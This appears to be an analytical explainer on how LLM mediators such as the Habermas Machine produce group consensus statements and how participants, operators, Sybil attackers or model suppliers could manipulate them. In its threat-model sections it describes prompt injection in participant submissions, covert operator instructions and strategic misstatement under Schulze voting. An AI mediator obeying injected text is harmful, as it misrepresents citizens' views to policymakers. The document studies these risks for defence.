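# Adversarial robustness of LLM-mediated consensus in high-stakes political deliberation

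## How does an LLM mediator turn opinions into a consensus statement?

Suppose five people each write a paragraph answering the question "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" One points out that 16-year-olds can work and pay tax. Another thinks most of them know too little about politics. A third would try it in local elections first, and the last two oppose the change but could accept a trial. When people weigh reasons like these before deciding a common question, instead of only counting votes, political theorists call it deliberation. A mediator is someone outside the dispute who looks for a position all five could accept. The mediator might write, "We would support a trial in local elections, with lessons on voting in schools." A text like this, offered to the five as their common ground, is called a group statement or consensus statement.

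An LLM mediator is a system built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that does the work of a human mediator. It turns a group's views into a proposed common statement, or guides the group's discussion towards one. It appeals mostly because it is cheaper and can handle larger groups. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public meets to discuss an issue and make recommendations, are slow, expensive and small, and no human mediator could read a thousand paragraphs and do justice to each. But a government or a party that receives a group statement may take it for what the public thinks, so anyone who can manipulate the statement has something to gain. Where they could interfere depends on how the system produces it.

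### The Habermas Machine, step by step

The best-known LLM mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on communication. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) also explains the procedure, using the voting age as an example.

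According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the *Science* paper and its supplement, participants first say how much they agree with a yes-or-no proposal, then write an opinion of three to ten sentences. They communicate only through the mediator.

The system then uses two language models. One, the generative model, reads the question and all five opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, each a separate attempt to express the group's common ground. Tessler and colleagues give 32 as an example batch size, while the explainer *Habermas Machine* gives 16. The designers prevented the model from putting forward exactly the same text twice, but nothing in the system forces the candidates to cover the range of views in the group.

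The reward model predicts how much a given participant would like a given candidate. Its input is the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and its output is a single number, so five people and sixteen candidates make eighty numbers. The researchers trained it on rankings by real participants, which they broke up into pairs and fitted with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If candidate A has the score s_A and candidate B the score s_B, the probability that this person prefers A to B is

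P(A over B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The system then uses only the order of the scores to predict how each person would rank all the candidates.

That last step was a deliberate change from a 2022 forerunner of the system, in which Bakker and colleagues used the predicted scores directly, either weighting everyone's equally or considering only the most dissatisfied member's. Adding up scores assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people and, as Tessler and colleagues note, may reward exaggeration.

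An aggregation rule, which combines individual rankings into one choice, then picks a winner from the predicted rankings. This election is simulated, as participants have not voted yet. The system repeats the process until it has four statements, which the participants then rank themselves. The group receives the winning statement, and each member writes a critique saying what they approve of and what they would change. The generative model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised candidates, which go through the same simulated election. Participants rank the revised statements, choose between the old winner and the new one, and state their position on the question again. A round on one question takes about fifteen minutes.

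Participants play a small part in this process. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), a critique from political theory, Palomo Hernández counts only four occasions on which they act. They write twice and evaluate twice, always alone and in private. The final choice between the two winners would be a fifth. Participants also did not choose the topics. An LLM generated the questions from a list of examples that the designers had written, and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke offensive or extremist replies. Palomo Hernández concedes that this is a feature of the experiment more than of the machine, since a group could bring its own question. But someone has to set the question, the instructions, the model and the rules, and whoever does so is the system's operator.

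### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze devised in 1997. For each pair of statements, it counts how many people rank each one above the other. If one statement beats every other in these comparisons, it wins outright.

The trouble is that majorities can run in a circle. Here is an invented case with five people and four statements:

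| Number of people | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | C, D, A, B |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |

Among the five people, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each by four to one, but D beats A by three to two. In the remaining pairs, A beats C and B beats D, each by three to two. Every statement loses to some other statement, so the pairwise comparisons alone do not determine a winner.

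Schulze's solution is to count indirect victories too. A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, so a chain of victories leads from A to D. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, which here is four votes. D is the only statement that beats A, and it does so with three votes, so any chain leading back to A has a strength of at most three. A therefore ranks ahead of D. The same reasoning puts A ahead of B and C, so A wins. In effect, the method overrides the narrowest majority in the circle, the three people who preferred D to A.

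The explainer *Habermas Machine* gives two reasons for using the Schulze method rather than a simpler voting rule. The first is that the method is independent of clones, which matters when a machine writes many of the options. If ten of sixteen drafts propose a local trial in slightly different words, and everybody ranks those ten next to each other, the ten neither split the vote for a trial nor gain from their number. The second is that the designers wanted some resistance to strategic voting, where people rank dishonestly to get a better result, although no ranked voting rule of this sort is wholly immune to it.

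The rule gives every ballot the same weight, but the ballots in the simulated election are the reward model's guesses at people's preferences. Tessler and colleagues point out that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. These people's ballots could therefore be wrong, and counting them correctly would not fix the error.

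### What the 2024 study found

The researchers built both the generative model and the reward model from Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. According to the explainer *Habermas Machine*, the generative model has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the reward model has 1.4 billion. The researchers trained the generative model in three rounds on its own output, keeping statements that participants had scored above five out of seven for quality.

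Tessler and colleagues tested the system's components separately and found that the simulated election, which chooses among drafts, contributed most to the statements that groups endorsed highly, more than the quality of the drafting did. The small reward model also predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that the researchers prompted but did not train for the task, though Gemini did better than chance. That comparison is from 2024 and may not hold for current models. It supports the narrower claim that a model trained on real rankings from the task can outperform a far larger one without that training.

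In one session from the supplement, which the explainer *Habermas Machine* retells, five people discussed compulsory voting. For this session, the four statements on the ballot came from four versions of the system, with and without training and with and without the simulated election. The full system won the first round with a statement that acknowledged some benefits of compulsory voting but was mainly against it. The statement also recommended that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without compulsion, which no participant had suggested. After the critiques, a version without the simulated election won with nearly the same text. Four of the five participants ended up against fining people who do not vote, while the fifth, who had dropped out of the critique phase, still dissented. A single session is not enough to rank the versions, but it shows that a group can adopt, as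 its common ground, a policy that none of its members put forward.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. In one experiment, with about 75 groups of six, participants preferred the machine's first group statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative. The machine's lead was modest, since chance would give 50%. The explainer *Habermas Machine* notes that the human mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants, so professional mediators might have done better. The machine was clearly faster, taking seconds to do what took people several minutes.

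The researchers compared people's positions before and after the process to test whether it brought them closer together or only produced statements they liked. Agreement within groups rose by eight percentage points on average, which the Taipei Times describes as equivalent to four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly split question. Groups without mediation did not converge, even when their members read each other's opinions, so exposure to other views alone does not explain the effect. Human mediators raised agreement by about as much as the machine did, according to the explainer *Habermas Machine*. The researchers found similar results when they repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the make-up of the UK population, with groups moving in the same direction on some of the topics.

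Participants approved of the statements revised after the critique round more than the first ones. This difference remained when the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort that participants had put in by then.

Critiques also changed whose views the statement reflected. To measure this, the researchers turned opinions and group statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and looked for the direction in which "yes" answers differ from "no" answers. Group statements usually fell between the opinions behind them. Tessler and colleagues write that the first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, but that after the critiques the minority received more than its share. This may be because people in the minority have more to object to and so write more of the critique text. The embedding method is rather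 improvised, as the explainer *Habermas Machine* notes. Participants themselves judged the machine's statements better than the human ones at presenting the majority position, and no different on the minority's.

### What has followed, and what else a mediator can be

The 2024 Habermas Machine is best seen as a starting point. Tessler and colleagues call its Chinchilla reward model small and dated, and say one could build the same machine from ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions. The original experiments only used groups of about five people. For a thousand people, they propose virtual tables of ten, with the system merging the tables' statements step by step.

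Other designs divide the work between people and machines differently. The table compares the Habermas Machine with a single chatbot; Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements; a facilitator that joins a live group chat; and Habermolt, a 2026 platform where AI agents take part on behalf of their users.

| Design | Steps that a model or algorithm controls | Steps that people control |
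|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Drafting, predicting rankings, choosing the finalists, revising | Participants write opinions and critiques and vote on the finalists; the operator sets the question and the rules |
| Single chatbot | Weighing the opinions, drafting and choosing, all in one step | Participants write opinions; the operator writes the instructions and decides whether anyone votes on the result |
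| Polis | Choosing which statement to show next, sorting voters into groups | Participants write statements and vote; the operator writes the opening statements and accepts or rejects new ones |
| Live chat facilitator | Writing messages into the discussion | Participants talk and make the decision; the operator picks the model and its instructions |
| Habermolt | Writing opinions and candidate statements, ranking them, counting | Users answer interview questions and can correct or withdraw what their agent wrote |

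A single chatbot is the cheapest of these. The operator pastes in the opinions and asks for a statement of common ground. Unless asked, the chatbot produces no rival drafts and no prediction of how each participant would rank them, so nobody can check afterwards whether it misjudged a participant. With the Habermas Machine, an auditor could inspect the predicted rankings, and an operator could openly change the counting rule to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues see this as a main advantage of the simulated election.

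It is less clear whether the extra steps produce better statements. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) compared ten ways of producing one statement from a set of opinions, from a single call to a model up to full elections among drafts. Language models judged how far the participants' agents would recognise each statement as their own, and whether a policymaker could draft anything from it. No method was best on both criteria. Because the test covered only ten deliberations and relied on language models as judges, it is weak evidence for any particular ranking of the methods. A trade-off between the two aims still seems likely, since a statement that all participants recognise as their own tends to contain few firm commitments.

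Another approach applies the fairness rule while the statement is being written. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) treats the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) as a step in a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of decisions made one after another. A language model stands in for each participant, and its probabilities serve as a measure of how well the text so far suits that person. A search procedure then looks for the statement that does best by the participant it suits least. In tests, the worst-placed participant fared better than under methods without such a search. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, can only choose among finished drafts, so if all sixteen neglect the same person, the winning draft will too.

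Habermolt keeps the Schulze method but delegates nearly everything else to agents. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a written memory, and can then join deliberations while the user is away. Any agent may write a candidate statement, and every agent ranks all of them. When a candidate arrives late, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents revise their order, and recounts. Users get a weekly email that shows them something their agent has done in their name. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote on their own resembled each other more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The interview group contained only 33 opinions, but the pattern suggests that some of the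 views counted are the model's rather than the user's.

Polis, which is older than all of these, needs no language model. The operator, called the convener, starts with a handful of short statements. Participants answer each with agree, disagree or pass, and can add their own statements of up to 140 characters. An algorithm reduces the votes to the few dimensions along which people differ most and groups participants with similar voting patterns. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the algorithm finds common ground by identifying statements that people both inside and outside any given group are likely to approve of. The result therefore consists of statements written by the convener and participants, and nobody drafts a compromise.

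Polis results also depend on the software's design and the conveners' choices, so they are not a neutral reading of the public. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least a hundred participants each. The software can report only two to five groups, regardless of the votes, and it determines which statements get attention first. Conveners set the tone with their opening statements and choose how strictly to moderate new ones. Participants had access to less than half of the statements that people wrote. Gelauff also found that nobody can reproduce the published groups from the voting data alone, because the software carries over part of each calculation from the one before. This suggests that conveners would benefit from running their own analysis after voting closes.

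A live facilitator guides the conversation and leaves the decision to the group. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Each person proposed a split before and after a five-minute group chat. In most rounds, a language model joined the chat. Some versions summarized what people had said, while others stepped in when the talk drifted or the group seemed to settle too early. None of the versions significantly increased agreement, though participants preferred having a facilitator to having none. The share going to some charities shifted by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though the model neither wrote a group statement nor set the allocations.

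## Who could manipulate the result, and what would they gain?

The groups in the charity experiment had $7,200 to share out, and few outsiders could have cared where it went. A deliberation is high-stakes when its output helps shape something other people have to live with, such as a law, a public budget or a peace process. It can also be high-stakes if it only lends legitimacy, because a plan is easier for a minister to defend if they can say the public agreed to it. In the real cases so far, deliberations have mostly offered legitimacy.

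### How far real deliberations bound anyone

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest use of a language model to draft common ground in a live conflict. From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on joint demands to world leaders. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups.

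Participants used the online platform Remesh to write short anonymous answers and vote on some of each other's. An algorithm estimated the votes they had not cast, and the team kept the answers most likely to appeal to every side. An OpenAI GPT-4 model condensed these into polished statements, and reviewers from all sides checked the wording. Everyone then voted on the statements, and no AI was involved in the count. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel each went through this process separately before the joint round.

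Because the three groups differed in size, the team scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least:

minimum agreement = the lowest of the three groups' shares in favour

A demand's score is the lowest level of agreement among the three groups, regardless of their size, so if 97%, 95% and 92% agree, the score is 92%. A call for "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" ranked first with 92%. All five demands scored at least 90% and went into a joint letter for the Alliance's advocacy work. The letter was not binding, and its backers were volunteers from the peace movement who did not represent either population. Even so, the organisers assumed from the start that they would have to show each side that the other could not skew the result.

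In a larger but gentler case, the London borough of Camden was the first place to try Waves, a model of mass online deliberation led by the think tank Demos, from September 2025 to March 2026. The subject was adult social care, the help with daily life that people may need because of age, illness or disability. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), over 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them. The organisers then invited a panel of 50, chosen by lot to reflect the borough, and 41 took part. More than 550 residents commented on the interim findings, and 30 of the panel came back to write "expectations" of the council, the government and others.

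AI played a limited role in Camden's digital democracy trial. Camden used Remesh but discarded its consensus predictions because it could not resolve its technical questions with the company. A second platform, on which the panel discussed and ranked ideas, was so awkward that the panel held its last sessions on Zoom. The residents drafted the final text there with the council's facilitators, so the trial provides more evidence about the stakes of online deliberation than about LLM mediators.

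Camden Council told residents in *Take part in Britain's largest digital democracy trial* (2026) that their views would "help influence both local and national decision making". In July 2026, the council's *We Care* (2026) presented the findings "for noting" to its Cabinet, the committee of councillors that runs the borough, and sought no formal decision. The findings will inform a care strategy due for approval in 2027 and a submission to a national commission on social care. Yet the same paper describes the project as providing "a wider democratic mandate", which is a strong claim for a text that 30 people finished.

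California has gone furthest towards giving such an exercise official force. In May 2026 the state opened Engaged California, its online deliberation programme, to every resident for the first time, to discuss AI's effects on work and the economy. It planned to collect comments from anyone and then hold live discussions with a smaller group (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, 2026). Two weeks after the launch, an executive order directed state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable" (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you*). Agencies therefore have to take the findings into account but can decide what is practicable.

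The report came out on 13 October. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (Newsroom America, 2026) identifies its strongest themes as making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the recommendations will help guide policy. It is less clear how much of the analysis a model did. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists Engaged California among the programmes that use LLM-based tools to combine contributions. Weinberg's institution, the Carnegie Endowment, is a partner in Engaged California. The state's innovation office mentions only its team turning comments into data.

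Governments also use AI to sort public input without having it mediate a consensus. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. Whoever controls the themes has a good deal of influence over what officials notice.

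### Four actors and what each can change

In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) divide attacks by the access they need. Some need only the text box available to an ordinary user, while others need access to the model's training data or the application's settings. Gudiño and colleagues argue that good security can in principle keep attackers away from the data and settings, but a deliberation has to let participants enter text.

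Operators and suppliers legitimately have deeper access to the system than outsiders do, so restricting access doesn't stop them from manipulating the result. A threat model, which states who might attack, what they can reach and what they want, therefore has to include them.

| Actor | What they can change | What it costs them | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Their own opinion, critique and votes | A few minutes of writing | The operator can read the text, but a false opinion looks much like a sincere one |
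| Outsider with many identities | How many people appear to hold a view | Little if anyone with a link can join; much more if organisers check identities | Repeated wording or bursts of activity may give it away, if someone looks |
| Operator | The question, the instructions, the choice of model, the rules and what gets published | Almost nothing, beyond the risk of exposure | Participants see the question, but often not the instructions or the rejected drafts |
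| Model supplier | How the model behaves in every deliberation that uses it | Considerable effort and risk to the company's reputation, but little extra for each deliberation | Very low; even the operator may be unable to inspect the model |

A participant can try to manipulate the result through prompt injection, which means writing their submission so that the model treats it as an instruction, for example to disregard the other participants. Gudiño and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary models are widely vulnerable to this.

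Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one actor takes part under many false identities. The difficulty of such an attack depends on how participants join. Camden's first phase used an open link with no sign-in, and everyone who took part could enter a draw for £1,000, which gave people a financial reason to enter more than once, whatever their views on social care. The panel was drawn from nearly 800 people who had expressed interest after that phase. In principle, someone who expressed interest under many identities could have improved their odds of selection, though they could have attended the live sessions only as one person. Camden reports no sign that this happened.

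"The operator" is often several organisations. In Camden, Demos selected and managed the technology, private companies ran the platforms, and the council led the sessions but had no say in which tools to try. Council staff also merged the panel's 142 proposals into 71 to remove repetition. Merging like this could remove an awkward proposal without any AI, and the people who made it might assume it had been rejected on its merits, though there is no reason to doubt that the Camden staff acted fairly.

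The supplier is the hardest of the four to watch. Weinberg argues that public bodies lack the staff to evaluate these systems, routinely waive their right to audit them, and depend on a few companies that can change how an algorithm behaves without asking. Election technology has international norms for monitoring, but these systems have no established certification standard. This argument concerns exposure to manipulation and would hold even if every supplier were honest. Operators can help a little by publishing the exact model versions they use, as Konya and colleagues did for GPT-4. Outsiders can therefore see that the model changed between the separate rounds and the joint one, but not how the change affected the statements.

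One actor can also fit more than one row of the table. A hacker who steals the operator's password gains the operator's powers. In a deliberation such as California's on AI regulation, the company that supplied the model would also have a direct interest in the outcome.

### What an attacker might want

The most obvious aim is to shift the statement towards a preferred policy. To see who would benefit, Gudiño and colleagues compared policy questions from the Habermas Machine experiments with British parties' 2024 manifestos. If an attack turns a group's "no" on a health policy into a "yes", every party that promised the policy gains, even if it had no part in the attack. Commercial interests could also gain from changing a result. The Camden panel's top-ranked idea for action was for the council to bring more care in-house, according to a separate impact report, also titled *We Care* (Camden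 Council, 2026). Private care companies would lose business if that happened.

Someone might instead want to erase a view. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could fold these into a general heading such as "community impact" and lose the specific complaint. Weinberg worries that summarising tools do this by accident. If an attacker did it deliberately, the omission would look like a familiar kind of error.

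People who prefer the status quo may only need to block agreement, which can take few votes. Camden's panel decided that 73% support would count as consensus. With 30 people voting, that means 22 votes, so nine dissenters were enough to block any of the five sets of expectations. The least popular set got 83%, or about 25 votes, and four more people against it would have blocked it. The minimum-agreement score has a similar weakness. If one side has only 20 participants, each of them who switches to "disagree" lowers that side's support by five percentage points. The rule that protects small groups from being outvoted also gives a few of their members something close to a veto.

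*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) also lists redirecting the consensus among the aims of injection attacks. An attacker may try to divert the group onto an irrelevant topic, so that it agrees on a statement about something it didn't need to decide. This suits an actor who expects to lose on the real question and lacks the votes to block it.

Finally, an attacker may want to discredit the process itself, and getting caught can be part of the plan. A ridiculous group statement, or proof that one person used a script to pose as a hundred participants, could do more damage than a quiet change of wording. Konya and colleagues did not publish separate figures for each side because they worried that someone might use their results to sow further division. That protected the participants, but it also means outsiders cannot check the published scores against the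 votes behind them. I think most organisers would make the same trade-off in a war.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

People deliberate to influence one another, so influence alone is not manipulation. A workable test for manipulation is whether someone deliberately made the statement different from what it would have been if everyone had honestly submitted the views they held and the system had followed its announced rules.

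Take the five people discussing the voting age. Suppose the one who thinks 16-year-olds know too little about politics reads the draft's proposal for lessons on voting and decides to support a trial. That person has been persuaded, so the statement should change to reflect their new view.

Now suppose one of the two reluctant opponents could accept a trial but writes that no trial would ever be acceptable, hoping to pull the compromise their way. This is strategic misstatement, and the mediator follows its rules but works from a false report. If the group's statement changes as a result, the test counts this as manipulation because it has the same effect on the other four, who receive a statement that misdescribes their common ground. Some people will find that harsh, since tactical voters do much the same in ordinary elections without breaking any rule. The remedy differs, because better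 security would not help against a participant who uses the system exactly as intended, though a different aggregation rule might.

In a third version, the same opponent describes their view truthfully but adds a line telling the model to ignore everyone else, or the operator secretly instructs the model to prefer a trial. In both cases the views are honest, but the model doesn't handle them according to the announced rules.

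In symbols, let V be the honest views of everyone entitled to take part, each counted once, and R the announced rules. V′ is what the system received and R′ is how it handled it. The comparison is between two statements:

S(V, R) and S(V′, R′)

Persuasion changes V itself, so it creates no difference between V and V′. Misstatement and false identities change V′, while secret instructions change R′. A successful prompt injection changes both what the system receives and how it treats the rest of its input.

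Language models complicate this because they can give different answers to the same input, so one changed statement proves little. A fair comparison needs many runs with each input. If honest input led to a statement backing the trial in 90 runs out of 100, and the actual input did so in only 40, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Researchers can make this comparison in a laboratory, where they have the original opinions and add the attack themselves. In a real deliberation, nobody has a record of what a liar sincerely thought, so V is partly guesswork.

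The test also misses a participant who wins others over with invented statistics, because those people sincerely hold their new views even though the reason for them is false. The test is only as strict as the rules the operator announces. The Habermas Machine's step-by-step procedure is specific enough for violations to be identified, but if an operator promises only that "AI will summarise your views", it is hard to say what would break that promise. An unfair rule passes too, if the operator announces it openly. Whether the rule gives the right answer when a group is divided is a separate dispute.

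A mediator can also tilt a statement without anyone intending it, because of how its makers trained it. This steering may do as much harm as an attack, but it falls outside this definition of manipulation, which requires intent.

### Has anyone attacked a deployed mediator?

The published accounts of the Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, the Camden trial and Engaged California contain no report of a deliberate attack. Gudiño and colleagues simulated attacks using data from the Habermas Machine experiments. Their real-world example comes from academic publishing, where researchers hid text in their papers to influence AI-written reviews. People do try to manipulate a language model when its verdict matters to them, but this literature contains no documented attack on a deployed LLM mediator. A case may exist elsewhere, since organisers' own accounts are no substitute for a systematic search of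 security incidents.

The absence of reported attacks is reassuring only to the extent that an attack would have come to light. If someone initially puts the chance that one of these processes was attacked at 20%, and organisers would detect and disclose an attack nine times in ten, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2%. If organisers would do so only one time in ten, it should fall only to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks closer to the truth, because false opinions resemble sincere ones, participants rarely see the model's instructions, and an organiser who has just announced a public mandate has little reason to look for fraud.

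The silence is still weak evidence against large, clumsy attacks, which staff reading the contributions would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence of how these systems would fare once they matter more. The peacebuilders' letter and Camden's expectations committed nobody to anything, so a rational attacker had little to gain. California's executive order has already raised the potential gain somewhat, and a state bill, AB 2103, would raise it further by making the programme permanent, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

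## Can participants gain by misstating their views?

A participant can try to shift a group statement without tricking the model, by describing views they don't hold. For example, an opponent of votes at 16 who would accept a trial could claim to reject one. Whether the lie helps them depends on how the system combines people's views. Voting theorists have studied that question for decades, but their results don't cover the steps an LLM mediator adds.

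### Ratings reward exaggeration

Suppose five people rate two statements, A and B, from 0 to 10, and the higher total wins. Three people slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B.

| | Honest ratings | Ratings if the two exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, each | A 7, B 5 | A 7, B 5 |
| Two people, each | A 5, B 7 | A 0, B 10 |
| Total | A 31, B 29 | A 21, B 35 |

A wins if everyone is honest, but B wins if the two participants who prefer it exaggerate. B would win by 32 to 26 even if only one of them exaggerated. In a majority vote, they would have nothing to exaggerate, and A would win by three votes to two.

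The three can retaliate by giving A 10 and B 0. A then wins 30 to 20, which is the majority vote multiplied by ten. Honest participants are at a disadvantage until everyone exaggerates, and then the ratings contain no more information than votes would.

The problem gets worse if the rule considers only the most dissatisfied person. With honest ratings, the lowest score for each statement is 5, so A and B tie. A single person can then make B win by reporting 0 for A. The rule is meant to protect dissatisfied participants, but it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate their dissatisfaction. The 2022 forerunner of the Habermas Machine used predicted scores in both of these ways. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* also favours the participant whom the statement suits least, but a dishonest participant would have to shift a model's probabilities rather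 than enter a false score.

Rankings remove this opportunity, since putting B first counts the same whether the preference is mild or intense. But if the two had really detested A, their rankings wouldn't have shown how strongly they felt.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem proves

Rankings still leave room for lying about the order. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of practically every voting rule. Their theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, if

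- at least three options can win, given suitable ballots;
- the same ballots always produce the same winner;
- no one person's favourite wins regardless of what everyone else wants;
- people may rank the options in any order.

Under such a rule, there is always some combination of preferences in which one person gets a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

Dropping one of these conditions can remove the incentive to misstate views. With only two options, for example, nobody can gain in a majority vote by supporting the one they like less. Participants also can't gain by misstating their views if one of them is picked at random and that person's favourite option is adopted, but few people would consider the result common ground.

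The last condition fails when opinions lie along a line. Say five people want a voting age of 16, 16, 17, 18 and 18, and the group adopts the average, which is 17. One of those who want 18 can claim to want 23, which raises the average to 18. If the group adopts the median (the middle value) instead, the same lie has no effect and the result stays at 17. Most political disagreements involve more than one number, so this exception rarely applies.

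The theorem proves that an opportunity to gain by misstating one's views exists, but not that anyone can find it. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) point out in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* that it gives little information about how often such opportunities arise or how hard they are to recognise.

### A false ranking that wins under the Schulze method

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which elects the statement that beats every other statement one-on-one. If there is no such statement, the method compares chains of victories. In this example, seven people rank three statements, and the three who prefer B consider lying about their rankings.

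| Number of people | Honest ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B |
| 3 | B, A, C | B, C, A |

| Comparison | Honest count | Count after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 4–3 | A wins 4–3 |
| A against C | A wins 5–2 | C wins 5–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–2 | B wins 5–2 |

With honest ballots, A beats both rivals and wins. The three then rank A last, although they prefer it to C. This creates a cycle in which A beats B with four votes, B beats C with five, and C beats A with five. B now has a chain of strength five to A through C, while A's only chain to B is its direct win, with a strength of four, so B ranks ahead of A. B also ranks ahead of C, because its direct win has a strength of five and C's best chain back to B has a strength of four. B therefore wins.

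All three have to lie for B to win. If only two of them lie, A and B tie, and if only one does, A still wins. But if two of them sincerely held the ranking B, C, A, the third could turn the tie into a win for B by lying alone, which is the sort of opportunity the theorem is about.

The lie is also risky. It works because A's two supporters rank B second. If they ranked C second instead, C would beat A by five to two and B by four to three, and the three who lied would have elected the statement they like least.

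Holliday and colleagues measured how much voters need to know about one another to gain by misstating their preferences. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to cast the ballots that would benefit them most in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network knew its own preferences and had limited information about the other voters. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, was easy to exploit. Its inventor said it was "intended for only honest men". Of the eight rules tested, Minimax and Split Cycle were the most resistant. Like the Schulze method, they elect any candidate who beats all the others head-to-head.

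The researchers didn't test the Schulze method itself. Its winner is always among Split Cycle's winners, but that guarantees little about how well it resists manipulation. Stable Voting has the same property, and networks could barely exploit it with 11 voters but did better with 10, when exact ties are possible.

The networks' gains depended heavily on the information they received. Networks given the winner of each head-to-head comparison learned to gain under all eight rules in two of the three models of how preferences are distributed. Those given only the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly gained little or nothing under Minimax and Split Cycle. People in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked the statements in private, so a participant acting alone would probably have done best to rank honestly. The study did not cover groups who coordinate their lies, as the three do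 in the example.

### Lying to a mediator that reads prose

Participants in the Habermas Machine rank the finalists themselves, so the seven-person example applies directly to that vote. They cannot submit the ballot "B, C, A" in the simulated election that chooses the finalists. There, the reward model predicts each person's ranking from an opinion they wrote before any candidate existed. To bury A, the three would have to guess what a statement like A might contain, then write an opinion that leads the model to predict they would dislike it.

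The list of options isn't fixed either. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, see two main attractions in using language models for collective choice. The models can write options that nobody had anticipated, and they can infer from what people write how they would judge those options. Both abilities also change what a participant can achieve by lying, because a stated opinion now affects which options are written as well as how they are ranked. When the reluctant opponent says that no trial is acceptable, the reward model may rank every draft with a trial low on that person's behalf, and the generative model may write fewer such drafts. If no draft proposes a trial, participants can't choose one even if they all vote honestly.

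The same lie could backfire. If the opponent seems impossible to please, the model may write a compromise among the other four participants. The simulated election would not prevent this, because the opponent still has only one ballot. Or the model may write a bland statement about teaching politics in schools, which the opponent likes no better than a trial.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the vote count over a given list of candidate statements, but not to the whole system, which writes a new list each time, partly at random, from the same text that determines the votes. This doesn't prove that the system is safe from manipulation, because a participant can gain from a lie that makes a statement they prefer more likely, even if it doesn't guarantee one.

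Existing mathematical guarantees for such systems don't cover lying. Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure, which produces several statements instead of one, gives sizeable like-minded groups fair representation if the model judges everyone's preferences perfectly. But if a participant states a false opinion, even a model that reads it perfectly will get their preferences wrong. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, allow for model errors and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. If a lie is treated as such an error, one extravagant liar could leave very little of the guarantee, because the result depends on the largest error about any participant.

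### Critiques as a second chance to bargain

By the critique round, participants have a specific statement to bargain over, which the model is about to revise. Someone who is happy with a local trial has a reason to hide it, because praise gives the model nothing to change. They could describe the trial as a painful concession and, in return, ask for a review after two years.

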